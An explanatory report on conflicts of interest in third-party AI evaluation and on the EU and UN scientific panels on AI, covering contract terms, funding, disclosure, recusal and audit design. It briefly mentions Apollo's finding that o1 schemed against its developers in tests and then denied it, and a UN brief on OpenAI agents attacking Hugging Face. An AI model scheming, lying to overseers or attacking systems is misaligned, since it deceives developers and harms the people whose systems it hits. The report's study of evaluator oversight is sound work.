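| Confidential information | OpenAI must permit its disclosure | The developer can identify business secrets for removal |
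| Unfavourable results | No stated limit on OpenAI's power to refuse approval | The developer cannot remove them |
| Effect of removals | The excerpts do not require an explanation | SecureBio states whether they materially affect its conclusions |

The two sets of rules could conflict. SecureBio assessed GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. If OpenAI used the terms in the excerpts, SecureBio could refuse to delete a bad result, and OpenAI could then refuse to approve the report. SecureBio may have negotiated better terms. It has published its own report on at least one other OpenAI model, GPT-5.5.

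Some review is reasonable because of the risk of leaks, and OpenAI has approved unflattering findings, such as Apollo's report that o1 schemed against its developers in tests and then denied it. The contract terms allow OpenAI to suppress a finding, but they do not show that it has done so. Readers cannot tell what the first draft of an approved report contained, and they will never see a report that OpenAI blocked.

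*Frontier AI Auditing* notes that developers usually grant access to non-public information through contracts written for a single tester, and that the public rarely sees the terms. OpenAI is therefore unusual in having published some of its terms, and other companies' terms could be stricter.

### The FrontierMath dispute

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, released a mathematics test called FrontierMath in November 2024. Mathematicians wrote hundreds of very hard new problems for it, and Epoch kept most of them unpublished so that models could not learn the answers in training. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, while the best earlier models had solved less than 2%.

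Epoch disclosed OpenAI's funding of the test only on the day of that announcement, in a revised version of its paper. Few people noticed until January 2025, when someone complained on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians had not known about the funding. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and their solutions.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, accepted that Epoch had made a mistake. He said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians. In Epoch's defence, he said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and that Epoch was keeping some back to check OpenAI's results. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, thought OpenAI's score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it before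 running its own test.

Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, and it scored about 10%. This did not show that OpenAI had cheated. The public version was different from the one OpenAI tested in December 2024, and Epoch pointed out that OpenAI might also have used more computing power, better supporting software or a different selection of problems.

The dispute established that OpenAI paid for the test, saw much of it and had a contract that kept this secret. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems or told Epoch what to conclude. The secrecy still did harm, because some mathematicians might have refused to help if they had known who was paying, and readers in November had no reason to ask what OpenAI could see.

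SecureBio has rules that would have prevented much of this. It does not give companies the solutions to its private tests, and it keeps a separate set of tasks that it shares with nobody. It also reports only overall scores, so a company cannot work out which tasks its model failed and train the model on them.

### Future access and future jobs

An evaluator that refuses payment still needs companies to give it access to their models. METR could not evaluate unreleased models without their cooperation, and a company that disliked a report could invite a different evaluator next time.

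Evaluators do not always lose access when they criticise a company. METR publicly criticised one of Anthropic's risk reports in May 2026, and in October Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team much more access. But METR is unusually well known, and dropping it would have embarrassed Anthropic. A little-known university group might have less protection.

People also move between companies and evaluators. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, as did at least four of the 48 people who wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*: Miles Brundage, Steven Adler, Girish Sastry and Cullen O'Keefe. Former employees may be a company's harshest critics, but they may also keep friends or shares there. An evaluator who hopes to join a company later also has a reason to avoid criticising it, and a declaration of past jobs would not reveal that.

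OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 shows that contact between insiders and evaluators can itself cause a dispute. Two of them had come from testing organisations. In mid-2025, Tomek Korbak was at the UK's AI Security Institute and Mikita Balesni was at Apollo Research. The third was Jasmine Wang.

The Associated Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he had been told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. The three also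 feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

Both accounts could be partly true. A safety researcher may need to talk to METR as part of the job and still break a rule by sending it a particular document. Outsiders would need to see the messages and the policy to judge. The dispute matters for METR's work because an evaluator learns a great deal from employees who answer its questions frankly, and they may stop doing so if they think they could lose their jobs for it. The dispute is not evidence that OpenAI changed any of METR's findings.

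### Donors with stakes in AI companies

Many think tanks and evaluators that avoid company money rely on philanthropy. The Logic's *Doom Inc* reports that the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, two non-profits that warn about AI risk, shared a significant donor, Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had also given OpenAI $30 million, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, had sat on OpenAI's board. Mantas Mazeika, a member of the EU panel, works for the Center for AI Safety, so he is indirectly linked to OpenAI through his employer's donor.

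This link is weak evidence of a financial motive, because Open Philanthropy's $30 million was a donation and would not have earned a return if OpenAI succeeded. The board seat is more relevant, since it made Karnofsky partly responsible for the company's decisions.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is a clearer case of a donor with a financial stake. In 2021 he led Anthropic's first large investment round, and he co-founded the Future of Life Institute. The institute has campaigned for a halt to developing more powerful AI, which would probably hurt Anthropic's business. Its public positions suggest that it does not protect Anthropic, despite their shared funder.

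Donors may have more influence over which questions people study. The Logic describes the organisations that warn about AI risk as a movement whose members share many ideas and are often connected to one another. A foundation that mostly funds people who worry about losing control of AI can affect a panel's priorities without pressuring anyone, just as a company can, by choosing whom to fund. Donors who care more about present harms can have the same effect through the campaign groups they support.

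Money can also pass through a government. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, sits on both the EU and UN panels. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) examines his links to the British government. The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a research fund financed by government, industry and philanthropy, awarded up to £697,756 over 21 months to LawZero, a non-profit Bengio founded. Bengio was also on the project's advisory board.

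A minister told the House of Lords that the board had no role in choosing individual grants, but did not say in that answer what interests its members had declared or whether any had stood aside. Kahl treats these as questions for the government and does not accuse Bengio of anything. The case also shows that a rule against indirect industry money would be hard to apply. Some of the fund's money came from companies, but the grant came from a government programme, and the public record does not show that any company chose LawZero.

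### Evaluators who gain from regulation

Evaluators can have a financial interest in stricter regulation, because a law that requires outside testing gives them customers. Most worries about industry ties concern the opposite bias, that experts might go easy on companies.

In 2024, critics such as the news site Pirate Wires accused Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, of promoting a bill that would create demand for his own company. The centre's lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill, California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and, from 2026, to hire outside auditors every year. Hendrycks had also co-founded Gray Swan, which sells tools for testing the safety and security of AI systems and launched publicly in July 2024, while legislators were still considering the bill.

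Hendrycks gave up his shares that month and said he would continue as an unpaid adviser. He challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to show that their motives were equally pure by giving up their own AI investments. This was a reasonable reply, since many of them stood to lose far more from regulation than he could have gained. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

Hendrycks had a real conflict of interest while he held the shares, whatever his motives. But there is reason to doubt that it explains his support for the bill, because he had warned about the dangers of AI well before Gray Swan existed and kept supporting the bill after he gave up his stake. Outsiders can rarely compare a person's position before and after a financial interest ends.

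*Frontier AI Auditing* raises the same question. It recommends that government purchasing rules require audits of advanced AI, especially for uses such as health and defence. Its authors include three people at METR, two at Apollo Research, one at Epoch AI and one at UL Solutions, a commercial testing and certification company. Two more work for the AI Underwriting Company, which could benefit if insurers relied on audits. At least six authors are also on the EU panel: Brundage, Bengio, Charlotte Stix, Michael Chen, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and José Hernández-Orallo.

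The paper lists these affiliations on its first page and explains that being an author does not mean agreeing with every claim. Most of the authors work for universities or non-profits and would not personally profit from a larger market, though their organisations might grow and gain influence. The evidence that companies restrict outsiders' access does not depend on who collected it, but the authors' recommendations on how much auditing to require deserve the same scepticism as a company's proposals for less testing.

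This interest could affect the EU panel's advice on the amount of outside testing that providers should pay for. A panel with evaluators but no company employees may underestimate the cost of a longer test.

### How the United Nations chose its panel

The United Nations gave company employees seats on its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly resolution that created the panel, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives it 40 members who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two members can share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot join. The resolution does not bar people who work for AI companies.

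The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), a research group at the University of Oxford, proposed a central committee of experts with "no direct ties to either industry or government".

Candidates had to disclose their conflicts of interest, and members must keep doing so. A June 2025 draft by the United Nations (2025) only encouraged disclosure, but it covered "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. The final resolution made disclosure compulsory and dropped those words. It covers interests that "may affect" a person's impartiality, which includes potential conflicts, but a member could argue that they need not declare a merely perceived one.

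The posts are unpaid, according to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. Three UN bodies reviewed the applications: the International Telecommunication Union, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and UNESCO. Secretary-General António Guterres then recommended 40 candidates, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026.

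There were 65 applicants for each seat. If only one in twenty had been highly qualified and free of company ties, the UN would still have had about 130 such people to choose from. It also had to balance regions, sexes and disciplines, but it could probably have filled the panel without current company staff. The United Nations' *FAQ* lists the private sector among the backgrounds represented on the panel, which suggests that the UN wanted this mix.

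Governments disputed the choice of panel members for other reasons. The United States objected to "the nontransparent way" the UN had selected them, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine objected to an expert nominated by Russia, citing a conflict of interest.

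### Company employees on the UN panel

Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* counts four panel members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft and Silvio Savarese, the chief scientist of Salesforce and a professor at Stanford. Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank that develops its own AI models, and Román Orús co-founded the Spanish company Multiverse Computing. Several academics on the panel have also founded companies.

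The EU's rules would have excluded at least the employees of Google, Meta and Microsoft. But the two panels do different work, and a company tie is more dangerous on the EU panel.

| | EU panel | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 60 | 40 |
| Main work | Helps enforce a law and can issue alerts about models | Summarises research on benefits and risks |
| Employees of AI providers | Barred | Allowed |
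| Members' declarations of interests | Published | Required, but missing from the July 2026 report |
| Pay | Fees for some tasks | None |

A Google employee on the UN panel could influence how a widely read report describes the company's work, though they cannot vote on whether to investigate Google. The panel's preliminary report, for instance, gives AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as a leading example of what AI has done for science. Barral, who sits on the panel, leads research at Google DeepMind but may have had nothing to do with the passage. AlphaFold's creators won a Nobel Prize for it, so a panel without Barral would very likely have chosen the same example.

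In that report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) also included findings the companies might not welcome. It warned that AI development is concentrated in a few firms and that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. The four company employees among its 40 members evidently either could not keep these points out or did not try. Readers cannot tell from the published text whether those employees softened anything in earlier drafts.

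Kahl describes the UN's process as an example of how to handle interests well. He writes that officials assessed candidates' declarations of interests before nominating them and agreed on measures such as recusal where necessary. Guterres told panel members at their first meeting that conflict-of-interest safeguards would help keep their advice impartial (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). If the public cannot see the declarations or who was recused from what, it largely has to trust that these safeguards work.

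The AI for Good Global Commission, which the ITU helped to set up in July 2026, is separate from the panel and does not write its reports. Common Dreams reports that Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, co-chairs the commission and that its members include the head of Amazon and a co-founder of Anthropic. But the two bodies are connected through the ITU, which also helped to select the panel and provides some of its staff, and through Salesforce, which employs Savarese.

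### Who pays for the UN panel

The panel has few resources of its own. The General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support it from existing budgets and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to contribute, provided their contributions were made public. The panel's July report names four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy created by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. The secretariat writes that the panel could not have done its work without these donors.

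In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticised how little the report disclosed. It did not give the size of each contribution, how much was money and how much was help in kind, or any conditions attached. It also left out members' declarations of interests. Tucker and colleagues wrote that this was "not evidence of capture" but was the reason the panel should publish detailed information about each member.

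They also found it awkward that a panel worried about the concentration of AI in rich countries and companies depended on money from three rich governments and a fund built on technology wealth. This is a fair criticism of how the arrangement looks, but it does not show that the donors affected the report, which warns about that concentration at length.

The critics also disclosed ties of their own. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that proposed creating the panel. Tech Policy Press published the criticism even though it had received money from the Omidyar Network, one of the funders the article discussed.

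### Whose evidence the panel uses

Tucker and colleagues also made a criticism that would apply even if no member or donor had company ties. They say the report warns that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems, but relies heavily on evidence from developers, or from organisations close to them, for its claims about what AI can do. One of their examples is an estimate that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months.

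That estimate appears to come from METR, which is not a developer and takes no payment from companies for evaluations. Calling METR "developer-adjacent" is reasonable if the term means it needs companies' cooperation, but that does not show the estimate is wrong. Anyone can repeat much of the work on public models.

A stronger example comes from a post on the personal blog flyingpenguin, *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*. It traces the report's box on the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to three sources. Two were Anthropic's own pages, and a participant in Anthropic's programme for sharing the model wrote the third. The post is hostile, but readers can check its references. Anthropic had an interest in presenting Mythos as powerful, and none of the three sources gave the panel an independent test of the model. A panel of 40 people who had never dealt with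 a technology company could have made the same mistake.

Tucker and colleagues also questioned why the report gave so much more space to advanced AI and catastrophic risks than to harms from existing systems. They noted that this emphasis matched the research interests of some prominent members, though they did not doubt those members' integrity. Dignum had already taken a side in this debate when she opposed a section on long-term risks in the EU's 2018 expert group. Both sides' priorities may be sincere. The panel could answer the criticism by explaining how it chose its topics.

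The panel has stronger safeguards for its independence from governments. Tucker and colleagues asked whether states could filter its conclusions, as they do with the UN climate panel's summaries, which governments approve line by line. The United Nations says that the AI panel's findings need no UN review or approval. The secretariat's editors answer to the panel on content, although the coordinating UN office has its own interest in AI policy. Oweke, who had negotiated on AI at the UN for a group of 134 developing countries, said that rich countries firmly opposed giving governments more influence, while almost everyone agreed that the panel should be kept independent of large technology companies.

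### The Byline Times report

The dispute returned in September 2026, when *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest.

Such a link is indirect because the donor puts money into an AI company and also supports a panel member's organisation, so the member may never have dealt with the company. As the cases of Open Philanthropy and Tallinn show, it matters whether the donor made a gift or bought shares, whether it still holds the shares, and whether the member's work depends on the donor's money. Acknowledging that conflicts exist is also not the same as admitting that they affected the panel's work. The General Assembly's resolution requires members to disclose conflicts, which implies that some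 are expected.

Four days before the article appeared, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief about the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) concluded that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked and that current training methods could lead agents to adopt goals of their own. These conclusions are hard to reconcile with the simple explanation that donors are protecting their investments.

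Even so, a critical report does not prove independence. Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* argues that warnings about AI's terrifying power can be free advertising for the companies that sell it. If that is right, an investor in OpenAI might not mind a brief that presents the company's agents as dangerously capable. But the argument makes influence almost impossible to disprove, because both praise and alarm would count as serving the industry. A more useful test would be to compare the panel's drafts with its final texts and see whether members with ties to a company had argued for changes that favoured it.

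## Which safeguards against conflicts of interest work?

The EU panel, the UN panel and many outside evaluators ask people to declare their interests. Declarations take little effort and don't remove any experts. Stronger safeguards exclude people from some tasks, delay their moves between jobs or change who pays them. Researchers have run good experiments on disclosure and pay, but the evidence on the other safeguards is thinner.

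### Disclosure

Disclosing a conflict of interest is supposed to make people more sceptical of an adviser. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) using jars of coins. Volunteers guessed how much money a jar held and earned more for accurate guesses. Before guessing, each saw the jar briefly from a distance and read a suggestion from an adviser who had examined it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate. Others earned more if it was high, and only some of the volunteers they advised were told this.

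| What the adviser earned money for | Average suggestion | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16 | $14 |
| A high guess, not disclosed | $20 | $17 |
| A high guess, disclosed | $24 | $18 |

The warning led guessers to discount the advisers' suggestions by about $6 instead of about $3. But the advisers had raised their suggestions by $4, so the guesses still went up. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore suggested that the advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, or may have felt free to push their own interest once the guessers had been warned.

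These advisers never met the people they advised and had no reputation to protect, whereas panel members' colleagues read their drafts. Disclosure helped in some later experiments. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to take on a conflict, and more of them refused when they would have to disclose it. Sah (2019) found that disclosure could reduce bias when it reminded advisers of a professional duty to put clients first. A public declaration may therefore help most before an appointment, by leading a candidate to sell shares or turn down a consultancy.

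Disclosure may do less for the people who read it. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) ran a randomised trial at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* in which only some peer reviewers saw the authors' declared conflicts. The reviewers rated about 1,500 manuscripts, and those who saw the declarations gave almost the same ratings as those who did not. If members of the EU panel behave the same way, knowing that a rapporteur has a conflict of interest will hardly change how they read the rapporteur's draft.

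Declarations are still necessary, because nobody can take a member off a task over an unknown tie. The danger is that a regulator collects the forms and then treats the problem as solved.

### Recusal

Medical bodies differ on how much an expert with a conflict may participate. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, cites the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, which count a tie to a competitor's product as relevant. An expert with such a tie can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations it affects. In the D & A Pharma case, the Court of Justice rejected a similar arrangement for an expert who was running a trial of a rival drug. The coin experiment supports the Court's stricter view, since the advisers in it had no vote and caused harm only through their advice.

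In votes on the EU's scientific panel, recusal guards against bias in only one direction, because standing aside has the same effect on an alert as voting against it. Recusal protects a provider from a competitor's consultant who would vote for the alert, but it doesn't protect the public from a member friendly to the provider who would vote against it.

The panel cannot fix this by itself. The European Commission's implementing regulation allows the panel's rules of procedure to add detail on how to issue alerts, but it sets the majority as a minimum. The Commission would have to amend the regulation so that only members who are free to vote count towards the total. If 15 members recused themselves, an alert would then need 23 votes from the remaining 45 instead of 31.

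Recusal also costs the panel expertise on narrow subjects, although a recused member can answer written questions before the discussion begins.

### Cooling-off periods

Cooling-off periods can also apply to evaluators who go to work for a company they have judged, which is where the evidence of a problem is clearest. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) studied credit analysts who later took jobs at companies they had rated. Before they moved, these analysts gave their future employers better ratings than other agencies did.

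The prospect of an industry job does not always make people more lenient. deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) studied lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, and found that those who later joined private law firms had generally pursued tougher cases. A law firm may want to hire someone who has shown skill at enforcement, while a company that needs a good rating may prefer someone lenient. AI evaluators could face either incentive, but an evaluator who hopes to join the company they are testing seems more like the credit analysts.

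These studies show why a waiting period could help, but they don't measure how well one works. A waiting period would have serious drawbacks in AI, because the pool of experts is small and inside knowledge goes out of date quickly. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, recommends cooling-off periods in both directions but allows exceptions. For example, a recent company employee could do a narrow technical task on an audit but not lead it. Brundage and colleagues admit that the official leader might then lead in name only while someone else does the real work, and they suggest making leaders sign their findings.

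A cooling-off period does not end every conflict of interest. Many AI companies are private, so former employees may be unable to sell their shares at short notice. An engineer who left a provider two years ago could still hold shares in it and gain if their value rose. Panels that use a cooling-off period therefore also need a separate rule on shares.

### How four advisory bodies treat members' interests

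International bodies combine these safeguards in different ways. Tucker and colleagues compare three of these bodies in their criticism of the UN panel, mainly on who can see a declaration. The table adds the EU's AI panel to the comparison and also shows what can keep a member off a task.

| Body | Who declares | Who sees the declaration | What can keep a member off a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Committee members and outside experts | Anyone, in a searchable database | Fixed rules: a current job or shares bar all work, and a job within the past three years bars work on that company's products |
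| World Health Organization | Outside experts who advise it | Its staff, who disclose relevant interests before meetings and in reports | Staff can exclude the expert from part or all of the work |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Report authors, review editors and the panel's leaders | The people who review it, including a standing committee, in confidence | A conflict that the person cannot resolve, with rare exceptions for unique expertise |
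| EU scientific panel on AI | All members | Anyone, on the Commission's website | A job or contract with a provider bars membership, and the Commission judges other ties case by case |

Confidential disclosure forms may encourage people to disclose more, especially about their families, but outsiders then have to trust the reviewers. Tucker and colleagues prefer full publication of disclosures for the UN panel. They also say disclosure is not enough and call for a standing conflict-of-interest committee with rules on recusal.

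The EU's AI panel publishes its declarations of interest, as the medicines agency does, but it has no equivalent list of consequences for each tie. A scientist with a small shareholding can work out in advance that the medicines agency will not use them, but could not predict what the Commission would decide. Case-by-case review can keep a useful expert whom a crude rule would exclude, but it also lets staff treat two similar people differently, and it gives the decision to the institution that receives the panel's advice. A published table of ties and restrictions would help make decisions consistent, and a separate committee would help make them independent of that institution.

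### The Gujarat experiment

All these safeguards apply to people who already have a tie. Changing who selects and pays an assessor can prevent some ties from forming. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain polluting plants must commission a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator on an experiment with 473 plants, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. For two years, about half the plants kept the old system. The others, chosen at random, had their audits under new rules:

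- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers returned to some plants to repeat the auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a common form of air pollution, while the independent engineers found that 59% did.

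The new rules made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a limit. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system, a moderate improvement relative to how much plants usually differ. The worst polluters made most of the reductions. Some auditors worked under both systems during the same period and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the rules must have made the difference, not the auditors' character or training.

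Duflo and colleagues introduced several changes together in the experiment, so nobody can tell how much random assignment would have achieved without the repeat measurements. A regulator that copied only the cheapest part might get much less benefit. The state's regulator has since adopted random assignment.

The method is harder to use in AI testing than in pollution auditing. Honest AI testers can get different scores because they used different token limits, whereas engineers can measure the same chimney with the same instrument. AI companies can also often refuse to admit an evaluator, while the plants had no choice about being audited. Finally, random assignment needs a reasonable number of qualified candidates. If only three organisations can test a model for biological risks and two already work for the provider, only one is left to choose.

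### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have written their own rules. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of testing organisations. In December 2025 the forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for third-party evaluations. It covers access, conflicts of interest, publication of methods and control over the analysis.

Under the AEF-1 standard, evaluators' pay must not depend on their findings, and the provider must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Evaluators must also disclose potential conflicts, including financial dependence on the provider. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, has published how it applies each part. It goes beyond the standard by issuing its own report alongside the company's when the results are suitable for publication, so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

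Joe Bak-Coleman, who led the study of industry ties in social media research, found several gaps in AEF-1. The checklist covers staff who "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors", but not those with a job that ended last month, a past consultancy or a job offer. *PNAS*, a scientific journal, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

In one of Bak-Coleman's examples, a person who worked on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, yet METR could correctly answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. METR disclosed the talks anyway, though the standard did not require it to. In another example, a former OpenAI employee joined METR and worked on a report that assessed OpenAI, and the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention the person's recent job at OpenAI.

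AEF-1 also bars the provider under test from controlling the evaluator, but does not bar the provider's competitors from doing so. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, as one of its embedded assessors, who work inside OpenAI. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not necessarily bar Goodfire from the work. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the investment does not show that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Bak-Coleman also objects that the forum's donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that the standard cannot stop evaluators from worrying about future access.

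Most of these gaps would be easy to close by adding two questions to the checklist, one about the past four years and one about job offers. Future access is harder to address, because no form can remove an evaluator's need for a company's cooperation.

In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum called for further safeguards in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The letter opposes using evaluators that have other significant business with the company. It also calls for protection against retaliation and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. At least three members of the EU panel signed it: Miles Brundage, Adam Gleave and José Hernández-Orallo. A workshop summarised in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) similarly concluded that an organisation should not provide services to a developer and later audit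 it.

### Paying evaluators from a common fund

AEF-1 keeps the auditee-pays model, in which a company chooses and pays its own assessor. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes replacing this model with an AI Assessment Fund. Companies might each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, and the fund would choose and pay the assessors. The paper estimates that this would raise about $10 million to $50 million from each leading company. In the earlier example, 30,000 test runs cost $150,000, so even $10 million would pay for 66 tests of that size, before staff costs.

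A fund would keep one harsh report from affecting an assessor's next fee. Koivula and Tlaie would also rotate assessors who work with a single company, because long relationships create dependence. But companies might still share an interest in lenient testing and use their influence over the fund to keep out assessors who are strict with everyone. The proposal tries to prevent this by having an independent non-profit run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. It also suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, bring the first members together and provide the initial money. That would get the fund started quickly, but early funders often influence the initial rules.

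*Frontier AI Auditing* considers other payers, including insurers, regulators, an industry levy and business customers in high-stakes sectors. An insurer has good reason to want accurate results because it loses money if it underestimates a risk. It has less reason to care about a disaster that its policies exclude or that would cost far more than it could pay. A regulator cares about such disasters but needs a budget that does not shrink when politicians change their priorities.

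Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any of these models, because the evidence on them is limited. They suggest limiting the share of an auditor's annual fees that comes from any one client. Financial auditors often use a limit of 10% or 15%. Brundage and colleagues think AI may need a higher one, since there are so few leading companies. An auditor with five equal clients would get 20% of its fees from each.

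### An overseer of assessors

Auditors also need oversight. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the United States created after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud.

The AI version would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw the credentials of auditors who broke the rules. It could inspect an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated the pollution readings. Repeat audits matter in cases like METR's work at Anthropic, where no other team could examine the redacted evidence.

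There is some evidence that inspection improves financial audits. Lamoreaux (2016) found that foreign auditors the PCAOB could inspect reported more problems at their clients than those whose governments kept its inspectors out. But an overseer can have conflicts of its own. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, partly because former PCAOB staff had helped it find out which of its audits the board planned to inspect. An AI overseer would recruit from an even smaller pool of experts.

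To limit this danger, Brundage and colleagues want the overseer to have several sources of funding and many board members from outside both the AI and auditing industries. They also want several governments to appoint and remove board members, so that no single government can capture the overseer. These conditions are sensible, but they would take years to negotiate.

### What had been adopted by December 2026

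Evaluators and companies adopted voluntary rules faster than governments changed who pays for evaluations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, introduced four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Its protocols cover conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods and disputes. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

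*Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026. From January 2028, the law requires AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries. Because the companies commission the audits, the law appears to keep the auditee-pays model that failed in Gujarat.

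The AI Assessment Fund does not appear to be operating. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) called for a new body to accredit and fund evaluators. It stated that safety claims still relied entirely on companies' own evaluations or on vendors they had selected. That description leaves out government testers and METR's unpaid work, but it fits most commercial testing.

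| Safeguard | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AEF-1 | In use at Transluce, METR and SecureBio, but voluntary |
| Conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods for embedded assessors | Part of OpenAI's protocols |
| Compulsory outside audits | Law in Illinois, starting in 2028 |
| Regulator chooses the evaluator | The European Commission has the power to do this for its own evaluations |
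| AI Assessment Fund | Proposal |
| "Auditor of auditors" for AI | Proposal |

### A panel member whose employer tests the provider's models

Suppose a member of the EU panel works for a testing company that gets 30% of its income from one provider. Three other members suspect that the provider's newest model can break into hospital networks, and they begin drafting a qualified alert.

The form has no question about an employer's customers, but the member still has to declare the tie because others may reasonably see it as compromising the member's independence. The other members then know about the tie, but the journal experiment suggests they may not discount the member's arguments.

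The member should therefore stand aside from the discussion and the vote. The panel's rules of procedure, which must put the independence requirements into practice, could require this. Before leaving, the member can explain how such hacking tests work in general. If the member knows an unpublished result covered by a confidentiality agreement, it is better to request it from the provider through the AI Office than to press the member to break the agreement. The alert still needs 31 votes, but only 59 people can now vote.

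A cooling-off period applies only after a tie ends, so it would not address the member's current tie to the testing company. If the member resigned from the company the next morning and asked to rejoin the discussion, the Commission would have to decide whether one day was enough, because the regulation has no waiting period. The Commission should refuse the request, since the member may have worked on the tests in question.

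Choosing the drafters at random could help. The Commission could list the members who understand hacking tests and have no tie to the provider or its competitors, then draw the rapporteur and two contributors from that list. If the alert passed and the AI Office decided to act, the secretariat would have to appoint a rapporteur and two contributors to advise on the measures. It would need to check for conflicts again, because someone with no role in the alert might have a tie that matters for the measures.

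If the Commission ordered a new test, it could choose an evaluator other than the panel member's employer. A common fund would have reduced the employer's dependence on the provider's fees, but the employer would still need access to the provider's next model. An overseer could have a second team repeat the employer's original test, which would show whether the employer had missed something.

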